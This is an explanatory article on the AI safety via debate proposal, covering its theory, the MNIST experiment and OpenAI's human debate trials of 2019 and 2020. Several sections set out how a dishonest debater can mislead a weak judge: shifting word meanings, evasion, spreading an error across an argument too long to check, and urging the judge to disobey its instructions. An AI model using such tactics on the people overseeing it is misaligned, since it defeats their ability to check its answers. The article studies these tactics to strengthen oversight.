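# How debate experiments with humans and language models reshaped the AI safety via debate proposal

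## The 2018 proposal and the questions it left to experiment

AI safety via debate is a proposal for training AI systems on questions whose answers their supervisors cannot check. Two copies of a system argue about a question, a person who knows less than they do decides which argued better, and the verdict sets each copy's training reward. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the idea at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They hoped that a system trained this way would learn to answer honestly, because a dishonest answer would lose to an opponent able to expose it. Whether that happens depends on facts about people and machine learning that nobody could settle by argument, and researchers have been running experiments on them ever since.

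### Supervising work that the supervisor cannot check

Irving and colleagues first sort tasks by how much a person can contribute to training. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a picture, and the system learns by imitation. They cannot perform others, such as a simulated robot's backflip, but can recognise when they go well. For these, developers can use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the system's attempts and training makes the attempts they prefer more likely. For a third group of tasks, people cannot tell whether the work is good even after seeing it finished.

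*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives legal drafting as an example of a task that is expensive to supervise. Misplaced commas in laws and contracts have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, so the training signal for a drafting system would have to reflect every passage of a very long document. Paying experts to read the whole document for each training example would be prohibitively expensive. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) points out that people may also be unable to judge a superhuman system's answer, or even the justification it gives for the answer. Training pushes a system toward whatever its supervisor approves, so a supervisor who misses a subtle flaw rewards it. Researchers call the problem of giving accurate feedback under these conditions scalable oversight.

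A second AI system could point out flaws in an answer. But its criticism can be wrong too, and the person may be no better at judging the criticism than the original answer, so the criticism also needs a critic, and so on. Irving and colleagues arrived at debate by following this chain of criticisms to its end.

### How the game works

The simplest version has two debaters and a human judge.

1. Both debaters see a question.
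2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner, under an instruction such as to favour whoever said the most useful true thing.
5. The game is zero-sum: one side's gain is the other's loss, so each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

Suppose the question is where to go on vacation. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer, until the first debater objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If the first has no answer to that, Bali wins. Neither side lists everything relevant, such as beaches, prices or the time of year. A debater who abandons Alaska and proposes Hawaii should lose, since Bali was evidently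 a good enough reply to Alaska. This rule makes sense for players who already know the best arguments available, though it would be strange in a conversation between friends, who are supposed to learn from each other as they talk.

The debaters learn by self-play, the method AlphaZero used to reach superhuman strength at Go. A single model plays both sides, and training strengthens the moves that led to wins. The model starts against an opponent as weak as itself and faces a harder task as it improves. Using one model also keeps the sides evenly matched, which matters because a much stronger debater might tell lies that a weaker one could not refute. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) still train one model in both roles in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. People are too slow to judge every game, so Irving and colleagues suggested training another model to predict human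 verdicts and judge most of the games.

All of this happens during training. Afterwards, a user can ask a question and take the answer from step 2 without a debate, because the training debates have already shaped the system's answers. Some later designs still use a critic after training. In the scheme that Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras describe, the debate runs whenever someone uses the system, but without a human judge, and the user trusts the answer unless the critic finds a flaw.

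"Debate" also refers to a different practice, in which several already trained models discuss a problem in rounds and then take a majority vote, in the hope of a more accurate answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) distinguishes this from debate before a judge. The distinction matters because discussion among already trained models can improve one answer without training any of them to be more honest.

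### The central bet

The proposal rests on a claim by Irving and colleagues that, in the debate game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." The intuition is that an opponent can attack a lie anywhere and needs to find only one weak spot. The researchers regarded the claim as empirical and thought it might hold for some questions and judges but fail for others.

If it holds, they also hoped that both debaters would tell the truth as convincingly as they could at a Nash equilibrium, where neither could do better by changing its strategy alone. Training would have to get close to such an equilibrium and stay there, which is not guaranteed. For example, both debaters might learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer encounter any, and then lose to a copy that drifts back into lying. The trained system would also have to be about as capable as one trained without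 safety measures, or developers would have a reason not to use debate.

The rules differ from those of competitive debating in a way that human judges may find hard to accept. Tournament judges penalize a speaker for every argument left unanswered, but in the 2018 game a debater only has to show a flaw in one of the opponent's arguments, however many others stand, which keeps the exchange short. A judge who has just heard a moving speech with one misleading claim may not want to give the win to the side that caught the claim. The proposal does not require anyone to lie, since both debaters can defend the same answer, but Irving and colleagues assigned one side to lie in their experiments to see whether lying lost.

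### Why one line of argument can be enough

The theoretical case comes from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. NP is the class of problems whose solutions an algorithm can check in polynomial time, even if finding one seems to take far longer. Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying all the groups, yet checking a proposed list is easy. As of December 2026, nobody had proved whether P and NP differ. PSPACE, which contains both classes, is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial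 amount of memory, even if the computation takes exponentially long. One example is perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves.

Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm and asked which questions each method of supervision could settle. A judge working alone can settle questions in P, and one that checks a single system's answer can settle questions in NP. Each further turn of debate extends the range of questions the judge can settle. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, debate with optimal play can settle every problem in PSPACE.

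For example, in a very small game, White moves, then Black, then White again, and each move is either left or right, so there are eight possible final positions. The judge must decide whether White can force a win. The judge can recognise a won position on sight but cannot work through the game.

| White's first move | Black's reply | White then goes left | White then goes right |
|---|---|---|---|
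| Left | Left | White wins | White loses |
| Left | Right | White loses | White loses |
| Right | Left | White loses | White wins |
| Right | Right | White wins | White loses |

White can force a win by starting with right, because White then has a winning last move against either of Black's replies. A full proof has to cover both replies. In a debate, the side that answers "yes" plays White and the side that answers "no" plays Black. The honest debater goes right, the opponent picks a reply, the honest debater makes a winning last move, and the judge has looked at one of the eight final positions. If the game had a hundred moves, there would be more than 10<sup>30</sup> final positions, but the judge would still look at only one, after following a hundred moves.

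Debaters can often use recursion to give an ordinary argument the form of a board game. They narrow the dispute to one subclaim, then to a part of that, until the judge can decide it directly. The 2018 paper gives the example of counting the primes below 1,024, of which there are 172. Suppose a dishonest debater says 173 and has to give separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. At least one of those counts must be too high. The opponent points to it, the dishonest debater splits that half again, and after ten halvings they are disagreeing about a single number. The judge only has to do some addition and test that number for primality. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) later proved that for any problem debate can efficiently decide, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the problem's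 size.

The theorem assumes much more about the debaters. If the honest debater in the small game opens with left by mistake, Black goes right, White loses, and the judge reaches the wrong verdict even though nobody misdescribed a position. A single path is evidence about the whole tree only if both sides play optimally, and to know that right is the correct opening, the honest debater must know what lies beneath it. Likewise, in the primes example, the opponent can point to the false half only if it knows the true counts. The theorem therefore assumes that the debaters have unlimited computation and that the judge, though limited, never makes an error.

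Irving and colleagues acknowledged this and called the complexity results only analogies. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras later pointed out that the honest side may have to simulate an exponential number of steps, and that a theory of unlimited debaters does not show whether the dishonest side gains an advantage once both have limits. That question proved important in 2020, when researchers described obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments known to contain an error that neither debater can locate. The 2018 paper also notes that the halving trick works only for deterministic processes. If every step of a simulation involves chance, a dishonest debater can choose the random outcomes so that each step looks plausible but the overall result is extremely improbable.

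### The experiment with handwritten digits

The paper reports one formal experiment, on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. Both debaters see the whole image, while the judge, a small neural network, sees only the pixels they reveal. The researchers had trained the judge to recognise digits from six randomly chosen nonzero pixels (four in a second version) and then left it fixed. Each debater names a digit, one of them truthfully, and they take turns revealing one nonzero pixel each. They cannot lie about a pixel, but they can pick misleading ones. The judge then chooses whichever of the two digits it scores higher.

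Irving and colleagues used a search program for this experiment instead of training debaters. The program chose each pixel by playing out 10,000 possible continuations and using the judge network to evaluate the outcomes, which is a fair approximation of optimal play. The dishonest side could try all nine wrong digits and won on an image if any of them succeeded. In a variant, the dishonest side did not have to name its digit in advance, and it won whenever the judge, choosing among all ten digits, guessed wrong.

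| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Debate, lie not fixed in advance | Debate, lie fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |

Debate helped in every condition, but how much it helped depended heavily on whether the dishonest debater had to commit to its lie. With four pixels, this rule added about 25 percentage points to the judge's accuracy, twice the gain from debate without it. The successful lies were mostly claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9. This may be because debaters could reveal only nonzero pixels, so an honest debater could not show an empty spot where an 8 would have had a stroke.

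These numbers are weak evidence about human judges. The network had no strong prior beliefs about digits for a debater to overcome, and it never had to follow a chain of reasoning in words. The evidence it saw was always genuine. The debaters had more information than the judge, which may be a poor stand-in for being better at reasoning. OpenAI's announcement, also called *AI safety via debate* (2018), explains that each pixel stood for a point in a discussion because language models were not yet good enough to debate. A theoretical follow-up, *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019), kept the same kind of idealised judge. It generalised the pixel game to debates in which each side reveals features of the world to a judge who updates perfectly on them. The true answer wins if each debater has enough turns to reveal every feature the answer depends on, but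 with fewer turns the winning answer can be far from the truth.

The worries listed in the 2018 paper mostly concern people. People have belief bias, a tendency to accept an argument because they already like its conclusion, and an honest debater might never talk them out of a false opening statement. A judge with no training in a branch of mathematics would have to rule on a disputed lemma in a proof thousands of pages long. Some conclusions rest on many weak pieces of evidence together, so it is unclear whether focusing on one of them gives the right result.

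The researchers played an informal game with human debaters. Two people saw a photograph of a cat or a dog and argued in ordinary language about which it was, before a judge who could not see it. Each could reveal one pixel. For example, the honest player might say that a spot was the cat's green eye. The liar would call it a blade of grass, and the honest player would ask why there was no green just above it. The honest player usually won. However, the players had to limit how fast the judge could ask questions, because it is hard for a person to invent a detailed false picture quickly, and there is no reason to think it would be equally hard for a machine.

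### People in place of machines

The obvious next step was to study human judges properly, but language models could not yet debate well enough. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) argued against waiting for better models. If the uncertainty is about the judge, people can play the debaters too, and the experiment becomes social science with no machine learning. The findings about judges and rules could carry over once models are able to debate.

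Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei thought that a judge above some threshold of ability would probably reach better conclusions with debate than alone, because the debaters would supply facts and expose biases. Below the threshold, debaters would probably learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses, making the result worse than no debate. This was an intuition, and they did not know whether people fall above or below the threshold. They thought the answer could change, since researchers can select good judges, train them or have them work in teams, much as the psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting project had found and trained unusually accurate forecasters.

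Each experiment was meant to test whether, for a given task and judge, the *winning* strategy is honest. Honest debaters might beat a random group of opponents because nobody in the group had learned to lie well, so an experimenter has to find or train strong debaters before measuring the judge. The task also has to meet some awkward requirements. The experimenter must know the true answer, while the judge must find the false one plausible and be able to check some facts. The full argument must be too long to fit in the debate, since otherwise one side could write out a proof. A liar's tone or hesitation should not reveal the lie.

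Irving and Askell had already seen that small details could change the outcome of a debate. In an informal debate at OpenAI between experts in theoretical computer science, the lay judge chose the dishonest debater. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater got too little feedback to notice and correct the mistake. For the next debate, on how fast quantum computers can solve a standard logic problem, they let the judge ask questions throughout. All the judges identified the honest side, including several who only read the transcript. Two debates are too few to show whether debate works in general, but Irving and Askell expected human experiments to uncover rule changes like this one.

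Irving and Askell worried more that experiments with people would wrongly suggest debate works than that they would wrongly suggest it fails. Experts spend their careers trying to say true things, so they may lack the practice or inclination to lie well, and a trained model might not have those limitations. Repeated wins by honest human debaters would therefore be weaker evidence for debate than they appeared. A clear failure would be easier to believe, and useful because it would leave time to fix the method or switch to another. According to their announcement of the paper, OpenAI was by then starting such experiments and hiring social scientists to run them.

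## OpenAI's human debates of 2019 and 2020: how each failure changed the rules

Those experiments were under way by the second half of 2019. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues explain the purpose of the experiments by comparing an AI system to a hired physicist. If a company pays the physicist according to how good the answers look to a layperson, it encourages lazy and incorrect answers. An AI system with superhuman knowledge of physics would face the same incentive. The team wanted to find rules that would let a layperson get correct answers from experts. If they failed with human experts, that would suggest that training superhuman systems on open-ended questions will be difficult too.

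### Physics problems and lay judges

Two people who understood physics well stood in for the AI systems. One defended the correct answer and had to be honest, while the other defended a clearly worse answer. A judge who knew much less physics had at most ten minutes to read the debate and choose an answer. The team wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time.

The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that require a careful grasp of concepts but little mathematics. In one, the reader must work out what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. It stays the same, because a floating object pushes aside its own weight of water and the air weighs almost nothing. The team also tried a hidden-passage setting, in which debaters could read a text and the judge saw only what they quoted from it. They settled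 on physics partly because the judge has to deal with unfamiliar and confusing concepts, as the judge of a superhuman system would.

Suitable questions were hard to find. Attentive judges had to get them wrong often, debaters had to get them right reliably, and no single argument could settle them immediately. The debaters also had to know why the answer was right. A question about slinkies failed this last requirement because, although videos clearly show how the toy behaves, neither the debaters nor the experimenters could easily find a convincing explanation. The team did not expect debate to work when an expert can only say "I have seen it happen", so the experiments left out much of what experts know.

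Other questions were underspecified. Someone preparing the dishonest side would discover that there was a reasonable case for the supposedly wrong answer. In *Debate update*, which covers the work up to December 2020, Barnes and Christiano describe a later remedy, a "question-definer" whom debaters could ask about the wording of the problem. This person knew about as much physics as the judges and saw neither the debate nor the answer.

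In the first experiments, debaters took turns writing free text, up to 350 characters at a time. The plan was to show the transcripts to many workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and compare their accuracy with two baselines. The easier baseline to beat was judges' accuracy before reading anything, and the harder one was their accuracy after reading a single explanation, which might argue for the correct answer or an incorrect one.

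The workers who judged the debates rushed, even those who had passed a screening test, so the team switched to better judges who could talk with the debaters. Irving and Askell's two informal debates on computer science had suggested that letting judges ask questions might make debate work. But the team's debates still failed to work reliably, even with very smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them.

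Barnes and her colleagues concluded that they needed more than a statistical edge over a baseline. An honest debater can in theory always steer the discussion to the flaw in a dishonest argument, but in practice the dishonest debater often managed to avoid it. The team therefore wanted judges to be right almost every time, and wanted all participants to feel that the dishonest side was at a fundamental disadvantage. Checking whether a new rule met this standard was also much quicker than collecting enough judgments for a comparison. By the end of 2019 the team was mostly testing rules internally. They ran some debates, described what went wrong as precisely as they could, changed the rules and started again. Once a set of rules seemed to work, they tried to break it with harder questions, more debates or a bounty. This was a sensible way to find loopholes, but it meant that nobody was measuring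 how much debate improved on a judge working alone.

The team later returned to crowdworkers, hired through the recruitment service Positly, and again had trouble with them. Barnes and Christiano blamed the workers' poor judgments at least partly on inattention and weak critical reasoning, so they wrote a short test to select judges. To pass, a person had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong. The second condition excluded people who might be able to solve the debate problems on their own.

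### Pinning down an evasive debater

Debaters writing free text did not have to answer each other's questions. In one debate about melting ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the density of the ice varied from place to place. The dishonest debater avoided answering by pretending not to understand, asking for clarification and adding a question of their own. Judges found it hard to keep track of which objections a debater had answered. The two sides often just repeated the most persuasive part of their case in slightly different words.

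A better judge might not have done better. Barnes explained in a podcast interview with Filan (2021) that someone who hears two physicists accuse each other of a mistake, on a problem the listener does not understand at all, cannot tell which accusation to look into. The physicists do know, so the rules should use the debaters' knowledge of where the mistake is instead of leaving the judge to guess.

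A dishonest debater could also control how both sides approached the problem by breaking it down in the wrong way and filling in the steps with individually true claims. If they did this well, the honest debater spent the whole time attacking the wrong approach and never presented the right one. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, worried about a related imbalance between attack and defence that is familiar from policy debate, a form of American competitive debating. The team also worried that speaking first or last might give a debater an advantage. They decided that both sides should move at the same time, and that each should both build an argument and attack the other's.

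By the end of 2019, a round worked like this:

1. One debater defends a claim and the other defends an objection to it. Each writes a supporting argument of two to four subclaims. The whole argument, including the claim or objection at the top, can be no longer than 250 characters.
2. Each debater writes objections to the other's argument, again in at most 250 characters.
3. Each debater concedes or challenges every objection to their own argument. A conceded objection becomes part of the argument. To challenge one is to accept that the whole debate may turn on it.
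4. One of the challenged objections becomes the topic of the next round. This is the recursion, and it continues until nobody challenges anything or the debate reaches a fixed number of rounds.
5. The judge decides whether the claim in the final round is more accurate and helpful with the objection or without it. Earlier rounds serve only as context. Whoever wins the final round wins the debate.

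The team had not worked out who should choose the objection in step 4, so to be safe they let the dishonest debater choose.

The judge's instructions contained two assumptions that caused difficulties. One was that at least one debater never lies or misleads. A debater caught lying therefore loses, and the judge can treat as true anything both sides accept. This is much easier than weighing two long arguments against each other. But the assumption is false whenever both debaters lie, as they might early in training. Barnes and colleagues argued that honesty would still be the best strategy if the judge preferred it to each dishonest strategy more than half the time. But a model has to reach that strategy through small improvements. If the judge rewards only complete honesty, a model that lies a little less than before may gain nothing and never learn to be fully honest.

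The other assumption was that when a debate ended early because nobody was challenging anything, the judge could treat the conceded objections as probably valid and assume that the other claims had no obvious objections. The team was fairly sure that this was wrong. A dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning should raise any objection that has a better than 10% chance of succeeding. The honest debater should challenge that objection only if doing so gives a better chance of winning than conceding it and carrying on, and may therefore concede a bad objection.

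In *How should AI debate be judged?*, abramdemski (2020) put the problem to other researchers. Christiano answered that if no time is left, the judge should make a best guess from what the debaters said. If time is left and nobody has challenged anything, the judge should assume that the debaters could have defended every statement they made. A verdict under this rule is reliable only if the opponent can spot statements worth challenging.

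### Words that change meaning

Debaters could not define their terms in 250 characters, and the structured format made this a bigger problem. Barnes and colleagues illustrate it with prime numbers. The four primes up to 10 are 2, 3, 5 and 7. A dishonest debater who says there are five might count three up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". This total counts 5 twice, but the word "between" leaves it unclear whether the second group includes 5.

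The team first ran into the problem in a debate about an iceberg with an air bubble inside it, floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued roughly that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and pushes aside more water, so the tub overflows. This is false because the iceberg's weight, and so the amount of water it pushes aside, hardly changes. More of the ice is under water, but it only fills the space that the submerged part of the bubble used to occupy. The argument sounds right because "the iceberg" can mean either the ice alone or the ice and the bubble together.

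| Meaning of "the iceberg" | "Its displacement increases" | "So the water spills over" |
|---|---|---|
| The ice and the air together | False | Follows from the first step |
| The ice alone | True | Does not follow |

Neither meaning of "iceberg" makes both steps work, but the honest debater could attack only one step at a time. If they attacked the first, the dishonest debater said that the iceberg was the ice alone, whose displacement does increase. If they attacked the second, the dishonest debater said that it was the whole object, including the air, and an increase in that object's displacement would make the tub overflow. Either way, the judge saw a reasonable defence of the step in dispute. Philosophers call this a motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim, retreats to a modest one when challenged, and returns to the bold one afterwards.

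The honest debater could try to explain the switch to the judge, but this worked only sometimes because the explanation was long and hard to follow. The judge couldn't simply penalise ambiguity either, because honest debaters were ambiguous too. For example, "the displacement due to the iceberg" could also mean the volume of ice below the waterline or the water displaced by the iceberg's weight, and even "weight" had two senses, since air very slightly buoys up an iceberg. Displacement is a fairly simple concept, and the team expected less familiar ones to be much worse.

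Barnes first thought of making debaters write down in advance every claim they might use. But as she told Filan, a debate can go in so many directions that nobody could write such a list. Christiano mentioned the problem to Chelsea Voss, who had once done a project on a similar mechanism in complexity theory. Voss suggested putting the question to a version of the debater that does not know what has happened since.

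This became cross-examination, in which the system saves a copy of a debater each time that debater makes a statement. The opponent can later ask the copy a question of up to 200 characters and quote the answer to the judge. The copy has not seen which step is under attack, so it cannot adjust its answer accordingly. The opponent can put the same question to fresh copies about ten times and show the judge the most useful answer. This happens outside the main debate, so the judge spends time only on quoted answers.

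In the iceberg debate, the honest debater would ask the copies whether "the iceberg's displacement" covers the ice and the air or only the ice. If they usually say only the ice, the honest debater quotes that answer and attacks the second step, and if they usually say both, the honest debater attacks the first. If the copies contradict one another, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction. The copies may also refuse to choose, for instance by saying that neither description is correct. The honest debater then has to rephrase the question and, if that fails, quote the refusal as evidence of evasion. Barnes and colleagues thought that a dishonest strategy that beat cross-examination would probably combine evasion and inconsistency. They hoped this would be hard to keep up, since a debater who will not say whether a claim is true should not be able to build an argument on it.

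Cross-examination works best when the honest debater can predict its opponent's answers and plan an attack around them. Barnes and her colleagues assumed the honest debater could do this because both debaters would be copies of one model. A reader replied that each copy might reasonably focus on its own side of the argument, leaving the two with different information. The team suggested that the debaters share the model's internal computations as well as its weights, which would give each access to much of the other's reasoning.

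Cross-examination brings its own problem, which the team explained with a game of rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two. All four players are identical, teammates lose if they make different moves, and the other team can see anything they communicate. Whatever method a team uses to agree on a move, the other team can work out the move and beat it. But the first team can anticipate that reply, and so on without end. A dishonest debater under cross-examination is in a similar position, because it has to coordinate with its own copies while remaining unpredictable to its opponent, which is also a copy. The researchers thought the formal version of the game had no equilibrium. This was a serious gap because the original case for debate rested on what happens at equilibrium, and they did not know how training would behave.

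### From PSPACE to NEXP

Cross-examination also extended the theory. Under the 2018 rules, debate with optimal play can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with limited memory, but nothing beyond it. A computer could work out who wins such a debate by trying every possible line of play one at a time, using only about as much memory as one transcript takes up. That memory is limited because the transcript has to be short enough for the judge to read.

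NEXP (nondeterministic exponential time) is the class of problems whose solutions an algorithm can check in exponential time, even if finding a solution might take far longer. It resembles NP on a much larger scale, and the solutions themselves may be exponentially long. NEXP contains PSPACE, and complexity theorists generally believe it is larger.

For example, suppose a short program defines a network of 2<sup>100</sup> points by computing, for any two points, whether a line joins them. The debate is about whether every point can be coloured red, green or blue so that joined points never have the same colour. A solution is a list of about 10<sup>30</sup> colours, which no judge could read. In an ordinary debate, someone who falsely claims to have a solution can make up colours when asked. If the opponent asks about two joined points, the debater might answer "red and blue", and the judge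 cannot tell whether the debater would have given those points the same colours in reply to a different question.

With cross-examination, the opponent asks one copy for the colour of the first point and another for the colour of the second. Neither copy knows what the other was asked, so both must answer from a list the debater chose beforehand. If the network has no valid colouring, every list gives the same colour to some pair of joined points. An opponent with unlimited computation can find that pair, and the judge only has to compare two colours. A debater who answers at random does no better, because copies asked repeatedly about the same point will soon disagree.

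Barnes and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a long computation. Suppose a machine runs for 2<sup>n</sup> steps, its memory is too large for the judge to read, and a dishonest debater gives the wrong final state. The honest debater tries to find the error by repeated halving, as in the 2018 example of counting primes, but the dishonest debater can only describe the halfway state vaguely. After a couple of rounds, one reading of the description may fit the first half and another the second, so the honest debater cannot say which half is wrong. This is the iceberg problem on a larger scale, and the researchers saw ambiguity as one way the PSPACE limit would appear in practice.

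If the honest debater can question saved copies of the opponent about any bit of any state, the opponent has in effect committed to the whole computation without writing it down. Repeatedly halving the computation then works again, and ends at a single incorrect step that involves few enough bits for the judge to check.

Like the 2018 theorem, the proof assumes debaters with unlimited computation, so it shows what cross-examination could achieve with perfect players. Theorists still use the technique. In their 2026 proof that judges need to read very little, Brown-Cohen and colleagues have one debater simulate the judge's computation step by step. The other debater then points to an alleged error for the judge to check.

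### Imitating a copy of a person

Human debaters can't be copied, so the team looked for rules that would create the same incentives. The simpler method was to backtrack. If an opponent's answer to a cross-examination question surprised the questioner, the debate went back to the statement the question was about. The opponent confirmed what they had meant, and the questioner could choose different moves from there. If a debate ended without backtracking, each side had been able to predict every answer it wanted to use, so the effect was the same as if both had committed to their answers in advance.

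This relied on good faith, because a losing debater could keep claiming to be surprised so that the debate never finished. Barnes and Christiano advised debaters to tell each other as much as possible beforehand about how they would answer. The researchers were comfortable relying on good faith because the problem came from using human debaters, and trained models would not need the workaround.

Their other method used teams of two. In the 2019 version, one member of each team debated while the partners waited outside. A debater who suspected an opponent of changing a term's meaning to suit the moment could ask a question about it. The opponent's partner would then come in, read the debate only up to the disputed statement, along with any notes the debaters had left, and answer the same question. The questioner's partner would look at both answers and guess which came from the person who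 had been outside. A correct guess won the debate. If the opponent had been consistent, the answers should look alike and the guess should be no better than chance.

Barnes and colleagues published this version without having tried it, and a reader soon found a flaw. A blind guess is right half the time, so any team that thinks its chance of winning is below 50% should make an accusation even if it suspects nothing. The version that Barnes and Christiano describe removes the guess. Instead, the partner, who has seen the debate only up to the original statement, answers the cross-examination questions directly. This gives debaters a good reason to leave clear notes about what they mean.

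### Better answers, payments and probabilities

Even a debater whose terms never shifted could mislead the judge with true statements. In the iceberg debate, the ice does sink lower, and more of it is then under water, but neither fact implies that the tub overflows. The rules required the honest debater to choose a claim to attack, but none of the claims was false. Barnes and Christiano therefore added a question to every round, asking which answer was better given everything both sides had said in that round. The honest debater could recurse on that question and explain why the true claims did not support the conclusion.

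They also stopped asking judges whether a claim was true. Barnes gave Filan the philosophers' example "the king of France is bald", which is hard to call either true or false because France has no king. Under the later rules, the debaters gave competing answers to a question and the judge chose the better one. Each debater supported their answer by posing and answering subquestions, and the opponent could propose a different answer to any of these. Debaters could also express uncertainty, saying that one thing was probable and another possible, and beat a more confident opponent by showing that the confidence was unjustified.

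However, an answer can be accurate and still unhelpful, so the better answer depends partly on what someone needs it for. Barnes thought this would soon raise ethical questions. In policy debate, teams sometimes argue that the judges have a moral duty to vote for them regardless of the facts, and an AI debater could likewise warn a judge that something terrible will happen if the other side wins. Barnes did not want to ban moral arguments, because people will want to ask AI systems what they ought to do. But all the work until then had assumed that judges would follow their instructions, and she thought researchers would have to study what happens when a debater persuades a judge to disobey.

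Recursion also had a loophole. If a randomly chosen debater decided where the debate went next, the dishonest one could return to the same question whenever they were chosen, so the debate might never reach anything the judge could decide. The researchers worried as much about draws as about dishonest wins, since a method whose debates usually end in a draw is useless for training.

The solution was to deduct points for choosing where the debate goes next. At the end of each round, both debaters say whether they will give up a small part of their score to make that choice. If only one is willing, that debater gives up the points and chooses. If both are, the rules pick one at random, and if neither is, the debate ends. Suppose that each choice loses a debater one point and exposing an error earns twenty. An honest debater who knows where the error is and needs five choices to reach it gains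 fifteen points overall. A dishonest debater who makes five choices while attacking a sound argument loses five points and finds no error. The scoring favours honesty only if the honest debater knows where to look.

When debaters gave probabilities, training them to win taught overconfidence. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the winner is whoever gave the actual outcome a higher probability, the dishonest debater wins 98 times in 100. Barnes and Christiano replaced wins with a proper scoring rule, which gives the best average score to someone who reports what they really believe. Their rule scores each debater by the logarithm of the ratio between the probability they gave the actual outcome and the probability their opponent gave it. When the claim is true, the dishonest debater gains ln(0.9999/0.98),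 or about 0.02. When it is false, the dishonest debater loses ln(0.02/0.0001), or about 5.3. Over a hundred such claims, the gains add up to about 2 and the losses to about 10.6. The dishonest debater would still win most of the individual comparisons, so debaters had to be trained to maximise their expected score instead of their chance of winning.

The last rule change dealt with claims that depend on each other. A dishonest debater might say that A and B are both true and that together they refute the honest answer. The honest debater may be sure that at least one of them is false without knowing which. Giving each claim a 50% chance of being true is reasonable, but a judge who treats the two as independent would then infer a 25% chance that both are true. Under the new rule, when a debater asked a series of subquestions, both sides had to answer each one as if the questioner's earlier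 answers were correct. The honest debater could then give A a 50% chance and B a 0% chance if A is true, which makes the chance that both are true zero.

### Looking for people who could beat the rules

In August 2020 Barnes advertised for opponents in *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*, asking for people who were good at physics, argument and deception and who believed that a dishonest strategy ought to win. They would face practised honest debaters, whom OpenAI was offering $30 an hour, ideally for at least five hours a week over two months or more. The questions were mostly harder ones from the first few sections of *Thinking Physics*, along with some puzzles in probability and statistics. Judges selected through Mechanical Turk had five minutes to judge the final round. The team planned to start with a few people, fix any holes in the experiment, and then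 recruit more or offer prizes for dishonest wins. Irving and Askell had warned that experts may be too unpractised at lying to give debate a hard test, so the team was looking for people who could lie well enough to provide one.

Neither Barnes and Christiano's update nor the earlier account by Barnes and colleagues gives the number of debates, the share that honest debaters won, or how close judges came to the 90% target. Neither compares judges' accuracy with and without any particular rule. A single debate is enough to reveal a loophole, so the evidence for the failures is fairly convincing, but the evidence that the new rules fixed them is thinner. For cross-examination, it consists of the complexity result and the designers' impression in 2019 that the rule seemed to help in several examples. Barnes later told Filan that "experiments" was "a slightly strong word" for what they had been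 doing, which was more like having people pretend to be the models and seeing what happened when they played to win.

By the end of 2020, the team had an answer to each of these tactics, at least in theory. They had no answer to obfuscated arguments, in which the honest debater knows there is an error somewhere but cannot find it.

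## The 2020 discovery of errors that neither debater could find

Barnes had already encountered such an argument in late 2019, while playing both sides of a debate about water squirting out of two pipes. She believed that without friction both pipes had to squirt equally far, because otherwise someone could use them to build a perpetual motion machine. But in the dishonest role, she could appeal to Bernoulli's principle, which says that a fluid flowing at a constant height has lower pressure where it moves faster. The principle seemed to show that the pressure was higher in one pipe, which would make its water squirt further. In the honest role, she was fairly sure that this argument was wrong, but she could not identify the faulty step.

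A judge might well have preferred the perpetual motion argument, which is simpler. Barnes and colleagues did not want to depend on that preference, because recursion was supposed to spare judges from comparing whole arguments, but here the honest debater had no small claim to attack.

Judges accepted any argument that the opponent could not fault, so a dishonest debater could win, or at least force a draw, with an argument too long or confusing for either side to follow. The team called this the long computation problem, and one of their examples shows how it undermines the 2018 method of finding a false count by repeated halving. In the example, both debaters know the total for a large range and can count short stretches exactly, but can only roughly estimate the counts for mid-sized ranges.

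The dishonest debater overstates the total by eight and spreads the excess evenly. Each half is then about four too high, each quarter about two, and the excess is soon too small to notice next to the uncertainty in the estimates. The honest debater has to guess which half to dispute, and each guess leaves out about half of the remaining excess. After ten halvings, the stretch the judge checks contains an average excess of 8/1,024. If the estimates are good, the judge will find the dishonest debater's count correct more than 99% of the time.

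Geoffrey Irving and others had worried for years about arguments whose flaws neither debater could find. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported a new observation, that people could construct such arguments on purpose, in ordinary language. Dishonest debaters could do so frequently, and the result looked much like honest play. This might therefore be a general strategy for winning dishonestly, rather than just an obstacle on a few unusually hard questions.

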